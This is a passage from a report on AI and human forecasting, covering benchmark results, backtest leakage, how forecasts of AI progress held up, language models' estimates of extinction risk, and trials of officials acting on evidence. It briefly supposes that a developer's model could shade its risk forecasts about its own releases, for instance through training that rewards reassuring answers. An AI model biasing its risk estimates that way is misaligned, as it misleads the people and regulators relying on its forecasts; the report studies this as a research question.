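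Dominus tested whether any entry had added something to the market's forecast. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a standard correction for multiple tests. The correction requires stronger evidence for each entry because, among so many, a few will look better than the market by luck. Without it, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) did significantly better. Dominus thinks the correction shouldn't apply to these two, because other people had singled them out before the analysis began.

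On the adjusted scores, the 442 lost to the price on the day the forecasts were due, although the analysis describes it as the price they had been given. This is a little unfair to them, because the due-date price was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). But even against the older price that the forecasters could see, only 69 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, about a quarter, did better.

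Anyone who wants the probability of an event with a busy market can therefore read the market price and do better than most automated forecasters. The case for these systems is stronger where there is no market, which includes most questions a ministry or an AI company would want to ask. ForecastBench provides less evidence about their accuracy on such questions. The institute's own test models scored 68.1 on the Brier Index when given the market price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%. But those models couldn't search the news, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best systems would do. FutureEval is more informative because the bots never saw the Pros' forecasts, although some of its questions also appeared on the main Metaculus site, where there may have been a crowd forecast for the bots to find.

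A system can also be useful without beating the market. Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. It was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two forecasts was more accurate than using the market alone. The system's forecasts must have contained information that the traders had missed or underweighted.

Good Judgment draws a different lesson from a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The AI system in that test matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. This is weak evidence that people are better at knowing when a market is wrong, because the test was a backtest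 starting in November 2024 and the bank makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

### How backtests mislead

Before 2026, most claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters came from backtests. One came from the Center for AI Safety in 2024, and Hendrycks, who had helped propose forecasting tools for safety, was among its four authors. On 177 past questions from Metaculus, their system had a Brier score of 0.0934, better than the human crowd's 0.0952. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Halawi later tried the system on different questions and could not reproduce the result. The system had also beaten the crowd only after a statistical correction that nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts. Without the correction, it scored 0.0999.

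Leakage is usually the suspected cause in such cases, and it can occur even if no document states the answer. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test that uses only resolved questions, the answer must be no. A forecaster that has the test date can infer this without any information about her health. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in another dataset.

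Questions that researchers write from news stories after the events have a different problem, because the news mostly reports things that happened. One dataset included a question that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that dataset was too specific in the same way, and even weak models got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

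Search engines can leak information about later events even when the pages they return are correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently features the city's virology institute, because the engine ranks old pages by what people have cared about since.

The model's own memory is another source of leakage. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model, but they intend it as a guide for users and don't guarantee that the model knows nothing after it. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 said it didn't know when Biden had met Xi that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem either. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment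 in which the Brier scores of models told to ignore the outcome differed by 52% from those of models that didn't know it.

These faults also affect training. If a model learns from a question about who won a presidential election, it also learns something about who won the primaries, so answering a later practice question about the primaries is no longer forecasting. Putting the questions in date order helps, but then the model only practices forecasting a short way ahead.

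The AIA Forecaster has the most careful claim to parity with superforecasters based on backtests. In November 2025, Alur and colleagues reported that it had a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. They built a process to detect leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. Since each forecast draws on many search results, the share of questions affected could be higher. A forecaster that learned the answers to just 3% of the questions would improve its score by about 0.003, which is the system's entire lead. Leakage on this scale could explain why the system beat the superforecasters, but it could hardly explain how it got close to them.

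Bridgewater also ran a live test on 64 open markets in August 2025. The system did about as well as the market, but the company acknowledged that 64 questions were too few to show which was more accurate. Unlike the 2024 claim, Bridgewater's claim now looks roughly right, though perhaps a few months early. The evidence for this came only with the live results of 2026.

Live tests remove leakage, but a forecaster can still improve its chance of topping a leaderboard by gambling, because many questions in one period depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system asked in September 2024 to forecast American politics in 2025. A system that reported its actual uncertainty would average over both possible winners of the election. One that assumed a particular winner would do very badly half the time and very well the other half, and with hundreds of entries, the top system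 is likely to be one whose gamble paid off. A buyer should therefore look for systems that have done well over several separate periods.

### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these results concern the near future. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench has some longer-range questions, but most of its questions that have resolved so far had short horizons. For distant events, people can only check whether forecasters agree. Astral Codex Ten asked for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. A system from FutureSearch gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording. The forecasts are reassuringly consistent, but all three may be wrong in the same direction, and nobody can score them until 2040.

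The tests also barely penalize errors about small risks. A forecast of 3% when the true risk is 6% would mislead the AI developer with the 5% threshold, yet it adds only 0.0009 to the forecaster's expected Brier score. The same error lowers the expected FutureEval score by about 1.2 points per question, which is close to the Pros' entire lead in spring 2026 and well inside that round's margin of error. Two forecasters could tie in either test even if one of them consistently gave half the true probability for the risks that matter most to this developer.

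The tests also leave out conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tried AI systems on these around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as if they didn't quite understand the idea. Staff there expect gradual improvement and are working on a proper benchmark. They are also using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This lets them score the forecasts for every option, but only for forecasts about a game.

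None of these tests involves anyone who has to act on the forecasts. Good Judgment has proposed a new competition in which public and private decision-makers would choose the questions, forecasters would keep updating their answers, and time horizons would vary. This would better test accuracy on the questions that matter. To find out whether the forecasts led to better decisions, the organizers would also have to withhold the forecasts from some of the decision-makers and compare what the two groups did.

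## How well forecasts about AI itself have held up

On general questions, the best automated forecasters are now about as accurate as very good human ones. In the summer 2026 round that Wilson reported, professional forecasters' lead over the bots was close to zero. AI itself may be an exception. Alexander calls it a forecasting anomaly, where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, and reports that top human and automated forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, after these forecasters had given it a 5% chance that summer of doing so before the end of the year.

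A single miss like this proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but so many misses in the same direction are a concern. Automated forecasters may also have their own disadvantage, because language models are trained mostly on text people wrote when AI was weaker, and searching the news only partly corrects for that.

The weakness matters because people who work on AI safety mostly want forecasts about AI, and Alexander points out that they are much easier to persuade to use forecasts than politicians are.

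### The 2022 tournament

The longest record of forecasts about AI comes from people. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the rest of the century, and tried to change each other's minds. The experts' final estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was still roughly ten times the superforecasters' estimate.

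By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to four results that AI systems later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
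| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters expected much slower progress. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was bound to miss on all four forecasts, so these aren't really four separate mistakes. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT.

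The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect optimism about technology as much as knowledge of it.

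Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend line. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well under those conditions, but a ministry that paid for expert forecasts on these questions would have gained little over extending the trend in a spreadsheet.

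The institute also hoped to learn whose long-term estimates to trust by checking whose short-term forecasts had been right. But short-term accuracy had close to zero correlation with beliefs about the various long-term risks. The data therefore don't show that the superforecasters underestimated the danger of AI as well as its progress. They don't rule it out either, because the accuracy measure mixes AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and four AI questions are too few to test the idea separately. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people can. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

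### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

Forecasters mostly still underestimated AI progress after they had used chatbots themselves. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

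Some forecasts were far too low. In August 2025 Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel on AI and forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

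Todd says the earlier forecasts underestimated AI progress because of two errors. When progress sped up in 2024, Todd forecast a pace between the old and new ones, but the new pace continued. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. The same amount of progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% later doubles it from 10% to 20%, while someone thinking in percentage points expects 12%. Errors like these can be fixed, and Todd's forecasts improved after 2025.

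The ranking of the groups deserves some caution because Todd picked the forecasts, and most of them concern things that grew quickly. Anyone who always expects fast progress will look skilled when progress is fast. But forecasters also did well on a slower-moving subject, since most correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

One group's forecasts of AI benchmarks were good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made forecasts roughly a year ahead in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress.

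| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
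| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. On FrontierMath they came within a point, while Todd's later, more cautious forecast was out of date within four months. So people could forecast AI benchmarks well, at least for a year. But these forecasters had been recruited through a newsletter and posts on X, and nobody could have known beforehand that they were the right people to ask. They were also much worse at forecasting money and public opinion than benchmarks.

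Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the measures they could count was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July their preliminary figure was 75%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adopted an estimate by the testing organization METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. On that measure, the world was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. The whole group now expects it in 2027. METR's estimate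 is rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The forecast could therefore easily change again, and a law that takes two years to pass can't keep up with forecasts that change this much in one year.

AI capabilities may be easier to forecast than the politics around them. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that its technical forecasts held up, while most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Nardo argues that people who extrapolated straight-line trends did well at forecasting capabilities, but that this method doesn't work for politics, which will increasingly determine what happens with AI. Automated forecasters might help with political questions because they have practiced on elections and conflicts. A tool that is poor at forecasting the next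 model's capabilities could still be useful for forecasting whether a rival government will regulate that model.

### When the wording decides the score

A forecast about AI can score well and still mislead readers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, who gave a 2% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 40% chance by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2040. The panel's experts and superforecasters both had medians of about 20% for 2030.

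Mayland gave such a low number for 2027 because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. AI solved a problem in September 2026, but the 2027 question should still resolve No, and Mayland's 2% will get an excellent Brier score. An official who had read "2% by 2027" as a forecast of what AI could do would have been badly misled.

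For the later dates, Mayland's biggest consideration was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland had to decide how far to believe an executive with something to sell. Hassabis's estimate turned out to be only a few months early. This fits Todd's finding about company leaders, and it shows that forecasters can lose accuracy by simply discounting what interested parties say.

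Answers to broader questions about AI depend even more on wording. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two medians from the same survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labor it was 2116, 69 years later. Some of the gap is reasonable because businesses need time to adopt a technology. But rewording the question while keeping the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Very few forecasts of this kind have resolved, so there are few outcomes to calibrate them against.

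### Asking language models how dangerous AI is

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, directly asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a well-known survey of AI researchers. The question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction, or to disempower humanity in a similarly permanent and severe way. Kauk also asked for a 90% range, the most likely of four causes and a brief explanation. The models had no web access, and each was asked five times at every level of reasoning effort it offered.

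The models' median answer was 10.0%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 human researchers who answered the same question, the median was 5%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. In 88% of the models' answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

Kauk thinks these numbers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably reflect the training data, including published polls of experts. The narrow spread is consistent with this, as is the fact that 18% of the explanations mention surveys, experts or forecasters. More reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates, but they had no search tool and so had nothing new to reason about. The forecaster in Murphy's example, by contrast, kept revising its estimate as it found evidence.

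Two of the results are harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher risk estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Models reasoning at maximum effort also raised the top of their range by 2.7 points. The better models may understand something about AI that the others don't, or they may have read more of the same articles or been trained differently in how to discuss the subject. Kauk suggests a good test, which is to train a model without the published estimates and see whether it still gives about 10%.

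Until someone does that, the agreement among 241 models should carry little weight. Averaging helps when forecasters make different errors, but models trained on much the same text will tend to make similar ones. Individual answers were also noisy, which the median hides. Only about half of their variation came from differences between models and their settings, and the rest appeared when Kauk repeated the same request.

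More fundamentally, the question has no end date, so it can never resolve No. After extinction, nobody would be left to resolve it Yes. It also doesn't mention any decision, so a minister who fully believed the 10% estimate still wouldn't know whether delaying a model or funding more research would lower it.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, uses language models more narrowly, as simulated experts who supply some of the numbers in a larger risk model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of risk modeling to nuclear engineering. In 1975 American regulators published a study that broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. A risk model of an AI-assisted cyberattack does the same with the stages of the attack, each of which depends on the success of the one before.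 Where there are no data, experts have to provide the probabilities, and getting well-calibrated numbers from them is hard.

Simulated experts cost little to consult, and some of their estimates can be checked, such as how often attackers get past a particular defense. That makes them more useful than a single figure for the probability of extinction. However, errors multiply when estimates for successive stages are combined. If a model gives twice the true probability at each of five stages, the final estimate will be 32 times the true value, and ten simulated experts running on one language model may all err in the same direction. Jackson and colleagues add that the older engineering methods assume people can list the ways a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for general-purpose AI. The European Union's code of practice leaves the choice of method open, because it calls for developers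 of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define it.

### Disasters with no precedent

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI causing human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. In their view, writing that judgment as a percentage makes it look more reliable than it is.

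Experience corrects such estimates very slowly. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, and a government considers them equally credible. After ten years without a catastrophe, the government should be only 52% confident in the second forecaster, and after fifty years only 61%, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

Taleb's warning that forecasts create a false sense of security applies especially to automated forecasters. Users will come to trust a system that answers thousands of ordinary questions well, and they may also trust it about a rare disaster, even though its record contains almost no information about one. The 2022 tournament partly supports this worry, since the most accurate short-term forecasters did not share a particular view of the long-term risks. A yes-or-no forecast also does not show how large the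 harm would be. "A 2% chance of an accident costing more than $1 billion" is the same forecast whether the typical accident would cost $2 billion or $500 billion.

Forecasters can be scored on events that bear on AI risk and would come before the harm itself. In the AI Digest survey, they estimated the chance that each of OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models would rise during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these medians works out at 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge forecasters' skill. According to Epoch AI, forecasters mainly underestimated how much a model could help a non-expert make a dangerous weapon, and another study found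 the same error among superforecasters and biology experts.

This gave forecasters feedback on a subject much closer to catastrophe than FrontierMath is. But the survey's fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April. A company that controls such an indicator can change the outcome or remove the question. Even a perfect record on these indicators would not test forecasts of the last step, from a dangerous capability to an actual disaster.

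Another reply is that refusing to estimate a risk doesn't avoid the need for an estimate. If the AI developer in the earlier example releases a model without one, it is acting as if the risk were below its 5% threshold. This is correct, but it isn't a reason to believe any particular forecaster, since the developer's hunch might be no worse than the forecasting model's percentage.

How much this matters depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a safety measure costs that developer 1, instead of the 10 that a delay costs, and would prevent the same loss of 200. The measure is worth taking if the risk is above 0.5%, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 10% can both support it without settling their disagreement. They would still disagree about the delay, which is worth taking only if the risk is above 5%. Governments can therefore ignore the disputed probabilities when they choose cheap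 precautions such as incident reporting, but not when they consider halting development, where the decision depends most on the estimate.

Sarma and colleagues propose that agencies prepare for very rapid AI progress without first agreeing on how likely it is. Defense planners already prepare this way for a crisis over Taiwan, because it is plausible and would be terrible. Agencies could also decide in advance what would make them reconsider their assumptions. The report's triggers for doing so include AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks and the automation of more than half of AI research. Automated forecasters could help, because forecasts of when AI will reach a trigger can eventually be checked.

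### Models that forecast their own kind

When a language model forecasts the dangers of language models, its developer has a stake in the answer. A company might prefer a low risk estimate when it is about to release a model, or a high one when it wants to seem powerful. Its training could also shift the estimate unintentionally, for example by rewarding answers that sound reassuring. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. This is hard in practice. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their report, with people directing and checking the work, and Kauk had help from Anthropic's Claude.

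The risk estimates seem to depend a little on who built the model. Kauk found that models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American models, after allowing for differences such as price and release date. That doesn't show either group is biased, because nobody knows the true risk.

Even for occasional accidents, bias in a model's forecasts would take a long time to detect. If a model consistently gave 3% for accidents with a true risk of 6%, it would take roughly 300 resolved questions to detect the error reliably. Researchers could test for bias sooner by asking for the same forecast twice with only the company's name changed, or by comparing how models from rival developers rate each other's products. If OpenAI's model gave lower risks than Anthropic's model for OpenAI's releases and higher risks for Anthropic's releases, researchers would have evidence of bias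 without waiting for an accident, though they would still need outcomes to learn which forecasts were right.

Independent forecasts lose some accuracy because outsiders usually haven't seen a developer's internal tests. An outside body that had access to the test results and used models from several developers would give up less independence and less accuracy. It would need the companies' permission, or a law, to get that access.

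## Experiments that gave people forecasts or evidence before they decided

Even if an independent body sees a developer's test results and forecasts the risk correctly, the developer's leaders might misread or ignore the forecast. Researchers study this problem by giving a forecast or research finding to some people but not others, then comparing what the two groups believe or do. In most of these experiments, people changed their beliefs at least a little. They changed their actions less reliably, and mostly when the new action was easy or fitted something they already did.

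### Forecasting with an AI assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and unusually large trial. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, including the dollar-ruble exchange rate and how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. Each person could consult one of three chatbots. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

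The good assistant reduced the average error by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately poor one reduced it by 28%. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. This is strange, because the poor assistant's own forecasts were terrible. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated the number of refugees and migrants by 471% and the number of AI papers posted that month by 322%. (The good assistant underestimated the AI papers by 55%, so the habit of underestimating AI is not new.)

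Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing a question in numbers made people think harder, even if the numbers were bad. But much of the result comes from one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Some people apparently confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price and gave answers that were far too low. The poor assistant encouraged very high answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so this analysis is weaker evidence than the planned one, though its result is more plausible.

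The table gives errors on a scale where 1 is the typical spread of the control group's errors, so lower is better.

| Assistant | Average person, all questions | Average person, without Bitcoin | Group median, all questions | Group median, without Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Good | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Deliberately poor | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

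The last column is worrying because, when the Bitcoin question is excluded, the poor assistant made the average person more accurate but nearly doubled the error of the group's median forecast. It probably stopped people from making wild guesses but pulled many of them toward the same wrong number, and taking the median can't correct an error that many people share. A ministry whose analysts all consult the same model could have this problem without noticing, because each analyst would seem to be doing better.

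*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for the same effect among forecasters on Metaculus and found no sign that they had picked up language models' biases. But those forecasters are experienced and care about calibration, and the study did not randomly assign some of them to use AI.

Since the control group also had a chatbot, Schoenegger and colleagues could not tell whether people forecast better with an assistant than without one. Ming (2026) made that comparison in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, a pilot study with 77 students and residents of Berkeley, California. Participants worked in teams of three on live Polymarket questions, and 42 of them had a language model to help. People without AI had a Brier score of 0.147. The models alone scored 0.055, and the market scored 0.035.

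The results for people with AI depended on how they used it:

| Way of using the model | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |

The people who used the model to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. The results are weak evidence that officials should learn to reason with the model the way the best nine did, because Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards. The best nine were also more curious and more willing to admit they might be wrong, so they may have been better at forecasting with any tool. The groups are also very small, and people on the same team influenced each other.

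The overall average is more reliable. It is about 0.136 for everyone with AI, so access to a model closed only about an eighth of the accuracy gap between people without AI and the models alone.

Ming also tested a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. The share of people who reasoned back and forth rose from 21% to 30%, but people who would otherwise have copied answers did no better than people without AI. Users rated the experience about 1 or 2 out of 10, so busy executives would be unlikely to keep using it.

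AI can also join a discussion instead of waiting for questions. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), small groups made sports forecasts with and without such agents. The agents improved accuracy when the groups chose between two teams, but not clearly on over/under questions, which ask whether a number will be above or below a given line. The paper's explanation is that the agents help people who already know something about a subject and do little for people who are guessing. If that is right, they would do little for questions about unprecedented AI accidents, where nearly everyone is guessing. The participants were enthusiastic about the agents, and 89% thought businesses would want them for forecasting.

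### Officials who received evidence

Brazilian mayors have a lot of power over local policy, so they are better stand-ins for government leaders than online volunteers are. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with them. In the first, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a program for young children would raise test scores in their own town. Those who then saw the result of a real study moved their estimates about 30% of the way toward it on average. About a quarter of the officials didn't change theirs at all.

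The officials gave large studies more weight than small ones, but not enough. One American study was 38 times larger than another, but they gave it only about five times the weight.

The second experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention in 2016, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The session covered several trials in which such letters had worked. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns. Attending raised the chance that a town used reminders by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%.

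That is a large effect for a 45-minute session, but it is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Most invited mayors did not attend, so each invitation raised the chance of adoption by only about 4 points. Hjort and colleagues add that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked just as well. This matters for forecasting tools because they offer only probabilities. If mayors were responding to the advice to send letters and not to the estimate of how well letters work, a more accurate estimate would not have changed their decisions.

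In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied how 400 government officials, aid workers and researchers handle uncertain numbers. They met most of the participants at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events. Each participant assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school program, saw invented results that were better or worse than their estimate, and then revised the probabilities. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how precise the results appeared.

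People changed their estimates more after good news than after equally surprising bad news, and they paid too little attention to how precise the evidence was. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified. Their 95% confidence ranges were also 31% too narrow. Officials started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programs. They were not detectably more biased in how they used new results.

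Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among the Brazilian officials, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate preference. For an AI company that wants to release a model, good news is a low estimate of the model's risk. If the company's leaders react like Vivalt and Coville's participants, a forecast of 2% will reassure them more than a forecast of 10% alarms them, and even a balanced series of forecasts will leave them less worried than they should be.

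People took slightly more account of precision when they saw the number of people in a study than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. A forecasting tool might get a similar benefit from showing that its 6% estimate is based on four past cases instead of showing a range from 1% to 15%, but the experiment did not test this with forecasts.

The problem may become more important as AI starts to supply the evidence. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) found that AI forecasts of a policy's effects were much more accurate than assuming no effect or using the average effect from other papers. A government would need similar conditional forecasts to compare policies, and they would be especially useful where nobody has run a trial. The AI also gave wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict, which an official would miss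 by looking only at the central number.

### Why good evidence goes unused

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomized trials in which 30 American cities tested small changes to letters and emails to their residents, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. These cities should have been especially likely to act on the results, because they had asked for the evidence, their staff had helped to design each change, and lawyers and other officials had already approved it.

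The cities kept using the new version after 27% of the trials. How well it had worked made little difference. They adopted 25% of the changes that seemed to do harm and 30% of those with a statistically significant benefit. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, but that gap could be due to chance.

Adoption depended far more on whether the city had already been sending the letter before the trial. Cities adopted the change after 14 of the 21 trials (67%) that altered an existing letter, but after only 6 of the 52 (12%) that introduced a new one. After the other 46 trials of new letters, the city stopped sending anything. The cities didn't choose at random which letters would be new, so something else might explain the gap. But the gap also appeared within individual cities and for emails, which cost almost nothing to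 send. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to inertia. An existing mailing goes out anyway and only needs different words, while someone has to set up a new one again each time.

Of the 15 staff members who recalled the results years later, 14 recalled them correctly, so forgetting wasn't the problem either. When the researchers asked city employees what would help, the employees wanted their leaders to make the change a priority and ranked stronger evidence and reminders last. Academics and behavioral scientists had predicted an overall adoption rate of 32%, close to the actual rate, but they expected existing letters to have an advantage of 11 points instead of 55.

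The Brazilian data fit this explanation. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed them, the session seemed to have more effect in towns that already sent some kind of tax message. A risk forecast may therefore influence a release committee more as an extra line on a form it already has to complete than as a separate report, however good the report is.

### Forecasts that farmers acted on

The clearest case of people acting on a forecast comes from farmers in Telangana, a state in southern India, who have to decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will begin. *India's farmers could use better monsoon forecasts* explains that an early monsoon gives a longer growing season, which suits cash crops like cotton, while a late one favors lower-value crops like paddy rice. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research forecasts the start of the monsoon about 40 days ahead. According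 to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*, the forecast had been right in each of the previous ten years and in about 73% of years in a 50-year backtest.

*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this forecast in 250 villages, each randomly assigned to receive the forecast, an offer of insurance, or neither. Farmers who received the forecast changed their beliefs and plans, and those whose forecast was better than they had expected cultivated more. According to a University of Chicago summary, insurance encouraged optimistic farmers to invest more but didn't help them make better choices.

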